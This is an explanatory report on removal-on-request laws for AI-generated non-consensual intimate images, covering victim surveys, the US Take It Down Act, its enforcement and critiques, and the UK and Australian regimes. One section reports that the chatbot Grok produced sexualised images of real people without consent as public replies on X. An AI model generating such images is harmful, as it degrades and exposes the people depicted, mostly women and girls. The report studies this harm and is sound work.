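# Notice and takedown for AI-generated intimate images, and what it teaches about governing AI outputs

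## Intimate images, generated copies and the idea of removal on request

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of an identifiable person, real or fabricated, made or shared without that person's consent. It includes a private photograph that a former partner posts, a video from a hidden camera and a fake nude that a classmate makes from a school portrait. NCII that software has generated or altered is called synthetic NCII, and the US Congress uses the term "digital forgery" for it. Many countries now order online services to delete such images within a fixed time after a request. Under this approach, known as notice and takedown, a host (a service that stores or displays what its users upload) must remove content once it receives a valid request, but has no duty to look for such content without one.

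Photo-editing software could produce fabricated images before today's image generators existed. In late 2017, a Reddit user named "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos that carried the faces of famous women (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*), and "deepfake pornography" became the popular term. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that activists object to the term because "pornography" implies consent. The harm does not depend on deceiving anyone. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) reports that many of the tools for making such images label their output as fake, and cites research in which such labels did not make people think the videos any less wrong.

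Ding and Suresh also distinguish between sexual images of children and those of adults. A sexual image of a child is child sexual abuse material, which is illegal regardless of consent, and law enforcement bodies keep databases of known material for others to match against. An image of an adult doesn't show whether the person consented, so someone has to tell the host, and removal usually starts with a request.

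### Who is targeted, and how often

The broadest figures for adults come from a YouGov survey of 16,693 people in ten countries, run in mid-2023. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports that 22.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of five kinds of image-based sexual abuse since turning 18. Threats to share an image were the most common (14.5%), followed by secret photography or filming (14.2%), actual sharing (12.3%) and theft of images from a device or account (9.7%). In addition, 8.0% said that someone had digitally altered a picture to show them nude or in a sexual way. Overall rates ranged from 13.6% in Poland to 29.8% in Mexico. About a third of respondents under 35 reported some abuse, as did 38.5% of LGBTQ+ respondents and 20.5% of others.

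The same survey found far lower numbers for deepfakes. Umbach and colleagues (2024) asked people who had reported an altered image whether it was a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. Only 2.2% of all respondents had been victims of a deepfake video in any way, and 1.2% said that someone had created one of them. The 1.2% compares with 8.0% for altered images of any kind, which is higher because it includes still pictures and every kind of editing software. The 2.2% figure has circulated more widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives it as the share of people of whom someone had generated non-consensual intimate images, but the survey question covered only deepfake videos. All of these figures predate the tools of the past three years and miss people who never learned that an image of them exists.

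Newer surveys focus on young people. *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026. Of these, 6.4% said that someone had shared sexual images of them without consent before they turned 18, and 26% of that group said the incidents involved AI. That is about 1.7% of the sample, or roughly thirty people, so the margin of error is wide. The researchers counted "I don't know" as a no, which lowers the figure. But their definition of AI included voice changers and chatbots, so a yes doesn't necessarily mean a fake nude.

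UNICEF said in a February 2026 statement that someone had turned images of at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year, affecting one child in 25 in some of those countries. In the United States, Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, that 6% of young respondents had been direct victims of deepfake nudes. The report's own survey of 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025, found that 44% had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated and 8% had created some.

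Women are the large majority in measures of who is depicted, but victim surveys do not show the same pattern. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models built to reproduce particular people, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and 96% of them depicted women. In the ten-country survey, however, 9.4% of men and 6.6% of women reported a digitally altered sexual image. In Australia, 37.5% of the boys whose images had been shared said AI was involved, against 19.7% of the girls. Image sharing had affected more girls than boys, so the AI cases were roughly 1.9% of all boys surveyed and 1.5% of all girls, a difference of a few respondents.

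Part of the conflict comes from what is counted. A survey counts each victim once, and only if the victim knows, while a count of models or images gives great weight to a few famous women whom a survey rarely reaches. The harm is also unequal. Among victims in the ten-country survey, women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report damage to their mental health, and men were more likely to say they had found the episode funny or flattering. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) attributes the difference to sexual double standards, under which a fake nude of a woman leads to shaming that has no equivalent for men.

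Far more people view AI-generated intimate images than make or share them. *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026) surveyed adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* gives the sample size as 7,231. Of those surveyed, 3.2% admitted to creating, distributing or threatening to distribute such images, and 18% had viewed them.

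### One image and the people who handle it

Suppose someone uses software to turn a holiday photograph from a woman's social media page into a fake nude. A company or research group trained the underlying image model, perhaps years earlier and for ordinary purposes. That developer is a provider, meaning it develops an AI system and makes it available to others. If it released an open-weight model, anyone can download the model's parameters and run or alter them outside its control. The law can place an upstream duty on the provider, which is an obligation on those who build or supply the tool that applies before any particular image exists. Arkansas has a version of this duty. Its attorney general may sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make such material if the developer had no reasonable safeguards in place.

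An intermediary between the provider and the user often adapts the model solely to make intimate images, or builds it into a nudify tool, a service or model that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. In May 2026, Minnesota passed a law that prohibits website and app operators from letting users do this.

In some places, including Texas, the user who uploads the holiday photograph commits a crime just by making the fake. The user who posts the fake, often the same person, faces the most laws, including the federal Take It Down Act of 2025, which also gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. The laws on posting and removal impose downstream liability, meaning legal responsibility that arises once an image exists and falls on the person who shares it or the service that hosts it.

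A search engine can stop listing the page but cannot delete the file. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, asking them to steer users away from such images and the tools that make them. The woman in the image may be the last to find out. She can ask for removal, go to the police or, in some places, sue. In the ten-country survey, 38.8% of victims had reported the abuse to the police, an online safety agency, a website or a search engine, and 30.9% had told nobody. Ding and Suresh object to removal-based remedies because these remedies place the work on people who may lack the money, time or strength for it.

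American law concentrates on the middle of this chain. Ding and colleagues sorted the technologies involved into 11 categories, including app stores, advertising platforms and payment processors, and then read the federal statute and 63 state laws from 44 states. The federal statute covers only distribution. The great majority of the state laws concern individuals, and just five explicitly address technology companies. Two of those five, in California and New York, are again about hosts. Minnesota's law is in addition to those counted.

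The chain can also be much shorter. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers requests in public on the social network X, and in December 2025 it gained the ability to edit images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how this collapsed four steps into one. Previously an abuser had to find a tool, supply a photograph, generate the fake in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X the tool is built into the platform, the photograph is often there already, and the reply containing the image is a public post, so no one has a chance to intervene between the image's creation and its publication.

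Fontana and colleagues collected two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They used an image-reading AI model, with human checks, to classify the roughly 50,000 in which Grok had produced a picture, and estimated that about 3% of these contained sexualised images of real people made without consent. Of the people shown, 80.9% appeared to be women or girls and 22.7% were private individuals. The category includes edits that put someone in revealing clothes, so some of these images may fall outside legal definitions of an intimate image. The count may be low, since the pictures from 1,436 conversations could no longer be retrieved, possibly because users or X had deleted them.

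### Where removal on request comes from

For most of the internet's history, an American host had no legal reason to answer a removal request from the person in an intimate image. Section 230 of the Communications Act, added in 1996, provides that nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else supplied. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that courts have used this rule to dismiss claims of defamation, negligence and housing discrimination against services over what their users posted. Congress was worried about the alternative, liability upon notice. According to FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, even a service that never moderated anything could have faced liability for any post that drew a complaint, and would have had to judge huge numbers of complaints quickly or risk a lawsuit. Whether the same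 immunity protects a company for what its own model generates is a separate question.

Two exceptions to Section 230 matter here. It is no defence to a federal criminal prosecution, although most courts that have considered the point have held that it still bars civil suits based on the same crimes. It also does not apply to intellectual property law, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so a host could face ruinous claims for its users' copyright infringement while remaining immune for their defamation. Congress dealt with that exposure in 1998 through section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which became the model for removal on request.

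The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls the arrangement a "grand bargain" between the creative industries and internet companies. The host names an agent to receive complaints. A copyright owner, or someone acting for the owner, sends a notice that identifies the material and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender must declare under penalty of perjury that they are entitled to act for the owner. The host must then remove the material "expeditiously", though the statute sets no limit in hours. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the host restores the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court.

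In return, the host owes no money damages for what its users did, and it need not monitor its service for infringement. According to the official text on GovInfo, the federal government's document service, a host loses this protection if it leaves up material it knows to be infringing, or if it profits directly from infringement it has the right and ability to control. Search engines have similar protection for their links.

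A host that ignores a copyright notice loses its protection from liability, and the owner can then sue it for infringement. Ignoring the notice is not itself illegal, so the system works because hosts face a real risk of being sued. Section 230 had largely removed the equivalent risk for intimate images. A duty to remove them therefore needs its own penalty, which the Take It Down Act provides by having the Federal Trade Commission enforce the duty.

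Victims have nevertheless used copyright notices for years because they had nothing better. *Reporting Revenge Porn* (De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues, 2021) examined 45 platforms, including some that specialised in such material, and found that only 24 let users report a particular image or video and seven had a category for intimate images shared without consent. Copyright at least gave a complaint legal weight. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of X in which copyright reports led to quick removals while reports of non-consensual nudity led to none.

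But copyright in a photograph ordinarily belongs to the person who took it, and the takedown procedure does not consider whether the person shown consented. A woman who took the picture herself can send a valid notice. If her former partner took it, he usually owns the copyright, and she cannot truthfully swear that she acts for the owner. The same problem arises if the picture came from a hidden camera. If the image is synthetic, she may be able to argue that it copies her own selfie, but if it was generated without any photograph of hers, she has no copyright to assert. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, she must sue or the image will be restored.

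The newer removal laws fix this by giving the right of complaint to the person shown. They still require a complaint to identify a particular item, which the host then removes. That suits a photograph or a film, where every illicit copy comes from one original. But someone with a generator can replace a deleted image in seconds with another of the same woman in a different pose or setting, and the new image will not be a copy of anything the host has removed. Ding and Suresh describe the result as "an unimpeded stream" of new images for victims to take down. Lawmakers therefore have to consider how much a duty to remove individual files can achieve against a tool that produces any number of them, and how far the law must also cover the people who build and supply the tool.

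## How a removal request works under the US Take It Down Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) sets two separate rules for intimate images. Section 2 makes it a crime to publish them without consent, and it took effect when President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. Section 3 requires online services to remove them on request. Services had a year to prepare, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing Section 3 on 19 May 2026. The two sections apply different tests, so an image can qualify for removal even if posting it was not a crime. The person who posted an image can also go to prison even if no one asked a platform to remove it.

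### Which services must take requests

The removal duty applies to "covered platforms", meaning websites, online services and apps that serve the public and fall into either of two categories. The first is platforms that serve mainly as a forum where users post their own material, such as messages, pictures, video, sound recordings or games. Social networks and video-sharing sites are examples. The second is platforms that publish, curate, host or make available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business. This category includes sites where the operator, rather than users, selects all the images.

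Congress excluded broadband providers, email, and services that consist mainly of material the operator has selected, where any chat or comments are incidental. A film-streaming service therefore has no duties under Section 3, and a newspaper's website probably has none. But if a reader copies the newspaper's photograph to a social network, that network must handle a removal request for it. Non-profit organisations must also comply, although the FTC normally can't regulate them.

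Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a note for privacy professionals, read the definition of "covered platform" as applying to each service separately, so a company may have to comply for a discussion board it runs even if its main business is something else. They find it unclear how broadly the FTC will interpret "service". They think a search engine is probably not covered, because it indexes other people's pages and offers no forum of its own, but a video site with the same owner is.

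### What a request must contain

Suppose a woman finds a fake nude of herself on a social network. Her request must be in writing and must include four things:

- her signature, which may be electronic
- information that is reasonably sufficient for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual, with any relevant details
- a way for the platform to contact her

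Someone she authorises can send the request for her. Section 3 does not require proof of identity, a police report or a court order. Unlike the sender of a copyright notice, she does not have to swear to anything under penalty of perjury, and it doesn't matter who took the original photograph. She doesn't need an account on the platform, according to the FTC's guidance for businesses.

The platform must explain its removal process in plain language, where people will see it. Much of the rest of the FTC's guidance is advice. The agency suggests letting people start a request directly from the image, giving each request a number, and telling the person whether the platform removed the image and, if not, why. In a blog post on the first day of enforcement, the FTC (2026) added that platforms "should be prepared to demonstrate compliance". Section 3 does not require platforms to keep records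 or publish figures, so outsiders have no official count of requests or missed deadlines.

The removal duty may not cover fakes, although the FTC's guidance says it does. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that Section 2 has separate offences for "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while Section 3, which creates the removal duty, mentions only the former. A court could infer that Congress meant to leave fakes out. The opposite reading looks stronger, because Congress defined a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and the headings of the offences for real images add the word "authentic", which would be unnecessary if the basic term already excluded fakes. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

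### The 48 hours and the copies

The platform must remove the image "as soon as possible" and no later than 48 hours after it receives a valid request. The 48 hours include weekends and start on receipt, even if no moderator has opened the message. Section 3 does not pause the deadline while the platform checks the complaint or asks a question. A request that lacks one of the four elements is not valid, though, so the 48 hours presumably start only once the woman supplies the missing part. The request must also come through the process the platform has set up under the Act. If she instead clicks a general button for reporting nudity, the platform may be able to argue that the 48 hours never began, so the design of reporting forms matters legally.

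Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". Under the FTC's guidance, the person who made the request does not have to report each duplicate. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a client note from the law firm Orrick, observes that it remains uncertain how hard the platform must look. The word "identical" is also narrow, since cropping a picture or saving it at a lower quality creates a different file that looks the same to any viewer. A perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when an image is resized or recompressed, would catch many such versions, but Section 3 doesn't mention hashing. "Known" adds a further limit, because a platform could argue that it had no duty to search for copies it was unaware of. The FTC seems to disagree, since it tells platforms in its guidance that they "must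 find and remove" duplicates.

The FTC also recommends hashing to stop removed images from reappearing. It asks platforms to consider sharing the hashes with StopNCII, a service for adults, and with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, so that other platforms can block the images too. Section 3 does not require platforms to keep removed content from being uploaded again (a "stay-down" duty), so if someone posts the same picture a month later, the woman has to send another request. The duty to remove copies also does not cover regeneration, the making of a new image of her, because a new image is not an identical copy under any reading. Each new image needs its own request, with its own 48-hour deadline.

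### Immunity and penalties

A platform that removes an image in good faith, based on facts or circumstances that make unlawful publication apparent, is immune from any claim over the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful. No similar protection covers a platform that examines a request carefully, decides it is mistaken and leaves the image up.

If that decision is wrong, the FTC can treat it as a violation of one of its own trade rules and seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The test is whether the platform failed "to reasonably comply", which gives some room for honest error. Nobody yet knows what counts as one violation. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down*, another law firm's note, considers whether the FTC could count every view of an image that a platform failed to remove as a separate violation. A picture with a thousand views would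 then expose the platform to penalties of up to about $53 million. Section 3 gives the woman no right to sue, so she depends on the FTC to act.

A platform might also cite Section 230's immunity for what users post as a defense against the FTC. The Act's removal provisions don't mention Section 230. The Congressional Research Service expects that a platform could ask a court to dismiss an FTC case on this ground, and that the FTC could reply that Congress implicitly repealed the immunity for violations of the Act. This defense has had mixed success in earlier FTC cases on unfair or deceptive practices.

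### The separate crime of publishing

The Act's criminal provisions apply to anyone who uses an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person. The other elements a prosecutor must prove depend on whether the person shown is an adult and whether the image is real.

| | Real image of an adult | Digital forgery of an adult | Either kind, of a minor |
|---|---|---|---|
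| Privacy or consent | The publisher knew or should have known that the person reasonably expected privacy | The person did not consent to publication | No such condition |
| Content | Not something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, and not a matter of public concern | Same | No such condition |
| Harm or purpose | Intent to cause harm, or actual harm | Same | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone sexually |
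| Maximum prison term for publishing | 2 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| Maximum prison term for threatening to publish | 2 years | 18 months | 3 years if real, 30 months if forged |

The offences concerning minors don't apply to material that counts as child pornography or as an obscene depiction of child sexual abuse under older laws. The Act also makes exceptions for law enforcement, medical and educational purposes, legal proceedings, good-faith reports and people who publish images of themselves. Agreeing to the making of a picture, or sending it to a partner, does not count as consent to its publication.

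The Act covers a digital forgery only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish it from a real image. A crude collage would not meet that test. A realistic fake with a visible "AI-generated" label is harder to classify, because a viewer could tell it was fake only from the label.

Section 2 does not prohibit making a forgery. Someone who generates a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his own computer commits no offence under the Act unless he threatens to publish it to intimidate her. Sending it to one friend is borderline, because Congress did not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service notes that a court using the dictionary meaning could find that a direct message to a single person is not publication, and that courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. At least one federal court, interpreting a different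 part of the same communications law, has taken a broader view of publication.

A platform can in principle commit this crime too, since Section 230 offers no defence to federal prosecution. Prosecutors would have to show that it knowingly published the image, which usually requires actual awareness of what the material is. One way to show that would be evidence that the platform ignored a detailed removal request. An older defence protects companies that merely provide access to a network, but it excludes those that own or control the service where the violation happened.

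### Enforcement since May 2026

In the week before the compliance deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies to remind them of their duty. The recipients included Meta, X, TikTok and Reddit, as well as Apple, Amazon and the dating companies Match Group and Bumble (FTC, 2026). The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* contains almost the same text as its public guidance and does not include any accusations of wrongdoing. On 19 May the agency opened a website for complaints about platforms that miss the removal deadline or offer no way to make a request. The FTC cannot delete images itself and tells consumers that only the platforms can.

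The next day the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. Most of its later public steps have been educational, including a September alert, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and an event for librarians scheduled for December, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). By early December 2026, more than six months after enforcement began, there were no publicly known FTC lawsuits against platforms under Section 3 or court rulings on that section. FTC investigations are usually confidential, so some may be under way.

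Criminal enforcement has been more visible. In June 2026, federal authorities in New Jersey seized two domains that hosted hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos of famous women, including heads of state, journalists and athletes. The Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes it as the first domain seizure under the Act. Italian police had alerted the Americans, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice on French charges. A federal judge had to find probable cause that the domains were being used to violate Section 2 before issuing the warrant. The seizure required neither a trial nor a removal request, and it took down more images at once than individual requests plausibly could have.

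*Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by NCOSE, an American organisation that campaigns against pornography, cites these seizures as proof that the authorities are enforcing the Act. The seizures show that the authorities are enforcing its criminal provisions, but not whether platforms answer removal requests.

Prosecutors have also closed sites by other legal routes. *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) reports that a state prosecutor obtained a court order in September against sites selling AI-generated sexual images of 1,200 people. In October, federal prosecutors in Virginia seized two domains that sold hacked intimate images of women and girls, and French police arrested the suspected administrator. The Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) does not mention the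 Take It Down Act, so the October seizures shouldn't be counted as a result of the Act.

James Strahler, an Ohio man, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*, he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025, sending them real and AI-generated nude images of themselves. He sent one victim's co-workers a fabricated video of her having sex with her father. He also made sexual images using the faces of boys in his community. Investigators found more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based AI models on his phone.

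The first man sentenced under the Take It Down Act received 15 years in September, Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* for the technology news site 404 Media. At most three of those years came from the Act, because that is the maximum for a single forgery count. The rest came from his guilty pleas to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. Most of his harassment also took place before the Act existed. Still, Ohio had no law aimed specifically at deepfakes, according to Cole, so the federal offence filled a gap there.

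Court Watch, a publication that follows court cases, reviewed the early prosecutions under the Act in *The Rabbit Hole* (July 2026). Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026), which summarises the review, reports three successful cases, each against someone who had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the Act would do as much about a former boyfriend or classmate who makes fakes of one person. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but federal prosecutors have limited time and are unlikely to prioritise an isolated offence with a maximum sentence of two years.

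### A removal form for a service that makes images

The warning letters of 20 May apply a law about removing images to companies whose business is creating them. The FTC (2026) announced that the 12 companies appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. The agency did not name them publicly (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply*, 2026), so outsiders cannot check what any of them has done since. In its template letter, the FTC (2026) quotes both tests for a covered platform without specifying which one applies. It refers to images "appearing on the platform" and gives each company 48 hours to get in touch about its plan to comply. It also states that the letter is not a formal finding of a violation.

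Some of these services may display users' results in a gallery or give each result a public link. The Act then works as it does for any other host, because a victim can find the image, identify it and request its removal. The Act is much harder to apply to a tool that shows each fake only to the customer who ordered it. Such a tool provides no forum for users, so the FTC would have to rely on the second test and argue that delivering the fake to a customer makes it "available". The operator would answer that it has published nothing, and that Section 3 allows requests only about images "published on the covered platform".

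Even if the FTC won that argument, the woman in the photograph would be unlikely to know that the fake existed or be able to give its location. The operator might also have deleted its copy already, leaving the only one on the customer's phone, where no removal duty applies. When outputs are private, there is usually nothing for her to ask the service to take down.

The FTC can still penalise such a company if it offers no request process, because that duty applies even if nobody ever uses the process. But a company can meet the duty by adding a form to its website, and can then keep making fakes without breaching Section 3, provided it handles any valid requests. Minnesota's ban, by contrast, applies to the nudifying itself.

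The FTC could also use its older power to pursue unfair business practices, which the Act leaves intact. In the warning letter, it mentions a 2018 case in which it alleged that disclosing people's intimate images without consent was itself unlawful. To use this power against a tool with private outputs, the FTC would have to argue that making the image is unfair even if the company discloses it only to the customer. It doesn't make that argument in the letters.

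When the chatbot Grok posts an edited picture as a public reply on X, the woman shown can send X a removal request because the picture is on a social network. If Grok returned the same picture in a private chat, she would face the same problem as with a private nudify tool.

### Whether the duty removes too much

The strongest criticism of Section 3 concerns lawful speech. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), by Miers, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious and gendered harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Miers traces the Act to an October 2023 incident in which classmates used nudify tools on photographs from two high school students' social media profiles. Supporters answer that platforms had long neglected victims. The White House's *ICYMI* (2025), a collection of statements from the day of signing, quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the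 bill, as saying that large technology companies could no longer "turn a blind eye". Before the Act, many platforms had no specific way to report such images and X had ignored complaints that did not invoke copyright, which gives his criticism a good deal of support.

Publishing a real image of an adult is not a crime under the Act if the image is a matter of public concern, but Section 3, which covers removal requests, has no such exception. This possible criticism has received less attention than the deadline. A news organisation could publish a photograph of naked prisoners that documents abuse by their guards without committing the crime, yet an identifiable prisoner could validly ask a social network to remove it. Many people would think he should have that right, but the same rule would also let an official have an explicit picture removed when it was evidence of his own misconduct.

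False removal requests are a danger mainly to lawful sexual material, such as the work of adult performers, whom a rival or a harasser could target. Critics are right that Section 3 has weaker safeguards than copyright law, because it sets no penalty for false requests and does not require a sworn statement. However, a valid request must concern an intimate image of the person making it, so a moderator can see that a political cartoon or a critical article does not qualify and reject the request. With sexual images, a moderator often cannot tell from the image whether the person shown consented to its publication, or whether the person complaining is the one shown.

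Section 3 gives the uploader no right to challenge a removal, and the platform need not even tell the uploader about it. A platform may set up its own appeals, but it takes a risk whenever it restores an image, because the good-faith immunity covers only removal. Copyright law lets uploaders contest a removal by filing a counter-notice, but that procedure would suit victims badly, since an abuser could get an image back online by filing a form and forcing the victim to sue. A better compromise, which Congress did not include, would let the uploader appeal while the image stayed down.

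The short deadline matters because wrongly keeping an image can cost a platform far more than wrongly deleting one. If a moderator thinks a doubtful request has a 1 in 20 chance of being valid, leaving the image up carries an expected penalty of about $2,650 at the maximum rate, while deleting it costs the platform almost nothing. This assumes that the FTC detects every mistake and always imposes the maximum. With no known case so far, the real risk is much smaller, and a large platform can afford to check. A small forum run by volunteers has the same 48 hours and may delete whatever anyone complains about. But a longer deadline would harm genuine victims, because a fake nude can reach a whole school in an afternoon.

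Critics also fear selective enforcement. The FTC alone enforces Section 3, and Congress gave it no criteria for choosing cases. It could pursue a company the government dislikes and overlook one it favours, and the favoured company's victims could not bring the case themselves. The general reminder letters went to 15 companies, including X, whose owner, Elon Musk, also controls the maker of Grok. The letters don't show whether enforcement will be impartial, because a reminder carries no penalty and the FTC has no record of cases yet to check for favouritism.

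The Act is harder to apply to encrypted private messages. Congress excluded email but included "messages" among the user content that makes a service a covered platform, and the FTC's guidance lists messaging services and says that intimate content might appear in messages. A service that encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them cannot inspect a reported image unless one of them supplies it, and it cannot search other conversations for copies. The Act doesn't order companies to weaken encryption, and its wording gives them a reasonable defence, since copies that a service cannot see are not "known" and a search it cannot perform is not a "reasonable effort". They could also argue that a private message is not "published". But Congress did not exempt encrypted services as it did email, so a cautious company might decide that it's safer to keep the ability to read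 messages.

The removal duty is also more open to constitutional objection than the crimes are. The Act regulates images according to their sexual content, so a court could apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The Congressional Research Service found that the highest courts of six states had upheld criminal laws against non-consensual intimate images, most of them under that standard. Section 2, which creates the crimes, shares important features with those laws, including demanding requirements about the publisher's state of mind and an exception for matters of public concern, but Section 3, which creates the removal duty, has neither of these. If a court struck down Section 3, the crimes would remain in force, because Congress provided that the rest of the Act survives if any part is invalid.

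## Removal deadlines in other countries

Under the Take It Down Act, a victim's request starts the 48-hour removal deadline, and nobody checks the request first. The United Kingdom has a similar design but gives the host more room to refuse. In Australia, a regulator investigates the complaint and then orders removal within 24 hours. In parts of Canada, a court or tribunal decides whether to order removal. South Korea funds a public centre that sends requests for victims. India gives platforms two hours, while the European Union sets no specific number of hours.

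### The UK's 48 hours

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April 2026. It added a removal duty to the Online Safety Act 2023, under which Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervises online services. Services have had to comply with the duty since 29 June. It applies to services where users can see each other's posts and to search engines, which must stop showing a reported image in their results.

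The person shown, or someone acting for her, sends the report. The sender declares that the image is an intimate image shared without consent, that they are entitled to report it, and that they are acting in good faith and believe the report is true. They also give contact details and enough information for the service to find the image. Ministers can add to these requirements by regulation, and the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) mentions that they might one day ask for particular evidence. Ministers cannot use this power to change the 48-hour deadline or the definition of an intimate image. That definition covers fakes because the underlying crime of sharing intimate images extends to pictures that only appear to show someone, including computer-generated ones.

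A service does not have to remove an image if it "considers" that the image falls outside the definition, or that the sender is neither the person shown nor her representative. The Act doesn't expressly require this view to be reasonable. *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a human-rights memorandum from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, defends the exception as a safeguard against malicious reports. The exception gives moderators an express right to refuse doubtful requests, which American law lacks, but it also helps hosts that dislike dealing with complaints. A victim whose report fails can use the fast-track complaints procedure that every service must offer, but the same service decides the complaint.

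The definition also leaves some room for the public interest. The duty covers only content that amounts to the crime, and a reasonable excuse is a defence to the basic offence, so a moderator should consider whether the person who posted the content had one. An official who wants to suppress evidence of his own misconduct would therefore have a weaker case than under the American removal rule. But this makes the moderator's job harder, because it requires judging what the uploader knew and why he posted the image, usually from very little information.

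British law also regulates the service's system rather than each removal. A service must operate "proportionate systems and processes" designed to take images down as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours at the latest. A well-run service that misses one deadline has not necessarily broken the law. This gives services less reason to delete everything anyone complains about, but it also means a service may have complied with the law even if it never answered a particular victim's report.

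The UK rule on copies is wider than the American one. It covers content that the service has identified as "the same, or substantially the same", so a cropped or recompressed version counts. It doesn't require the service to search for copies, but Ofcom's separate measure on matching image fingerprints is meant to do that. Chronicle.lu, a Luxembourg news site, reported the government as saying that victims would need to report an image only once, and that platforms would remove it across services and prevent re-uploads. But under the 48-hour duty as enacted, a woman whose picture is on five sites must still send five reports. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that ministers must designate a registry to pass information about such images to internet companies, and may later impose duties connected with it. *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime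 with new duties* (2026), a note by the law firm Osborne Clarke, adds that ministers could back those duties with penalties of up to £3 million.

Ofcom can fine a company that breaches the Online Safety Act up to 10% of the worldwide revenue it earns from the parts of its service that Ofcom regulates, or £18 million if that is more. Osborne Clarke also describes "personal criminal liability". When Ofcom finds a breach, it can issue a confirmation decision, a formal finding that may list steps the provider must take. Anyone who receives such a decision and fails, without a reasonable excuse, to carry out its requirements on intimate images commits a crime. The recipient is usually a company, and its executives become liable if they agreed to the failure or caused it through neglect. Managers therefore do not face prosecution for a missed removal deadline alone.

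The duty is in force, but the detailed guidance isn't ready. Ofcom publishes codes of practice, and a service that follows them counts as complying with the law. In September, Ofcom (2026) promised to consult by the end of the year on changing the codes to reflect the 48-hour deadline. On 25 November, Ferguson (2026) reported in *Ofcom consults on forcing tech firms to remove non-consensual intimate images*, on the news site thinkbroadband, that the consultation had opened. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) concentrates on fingerprint matching, so the deadline remains largely untested.

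Two other parts of the Act would help where a removal request cannot. The first, which is not yet in force, will let courts order a convicted offender to delete the images he holds, including copies on his phone and other intimate images of the same victim. Breaching the order will carry a sentence of up to five years in prison. The second part concerns chatbots. Osborne Clarke notes that a chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act if it talks only to the individual user, doesn't search multiple websites and doesn't produce pornography. Ministers now have the power to bring such services in, and must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have published draft regulations by then.

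### When a public body sends the notice

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 lets the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, order platforms to remove intimate images, including altered ones. Victims can complain to the Commissioner without first asking the platform. If the Commissioner is satisfied that an image meets the legal test, the platform receives a removal notice and has 24 hours, or longer if the Commissioner allows, to take all reasonable steps to remove it. The Commissioner can also act on an objection from someone who originally agreed to publication.

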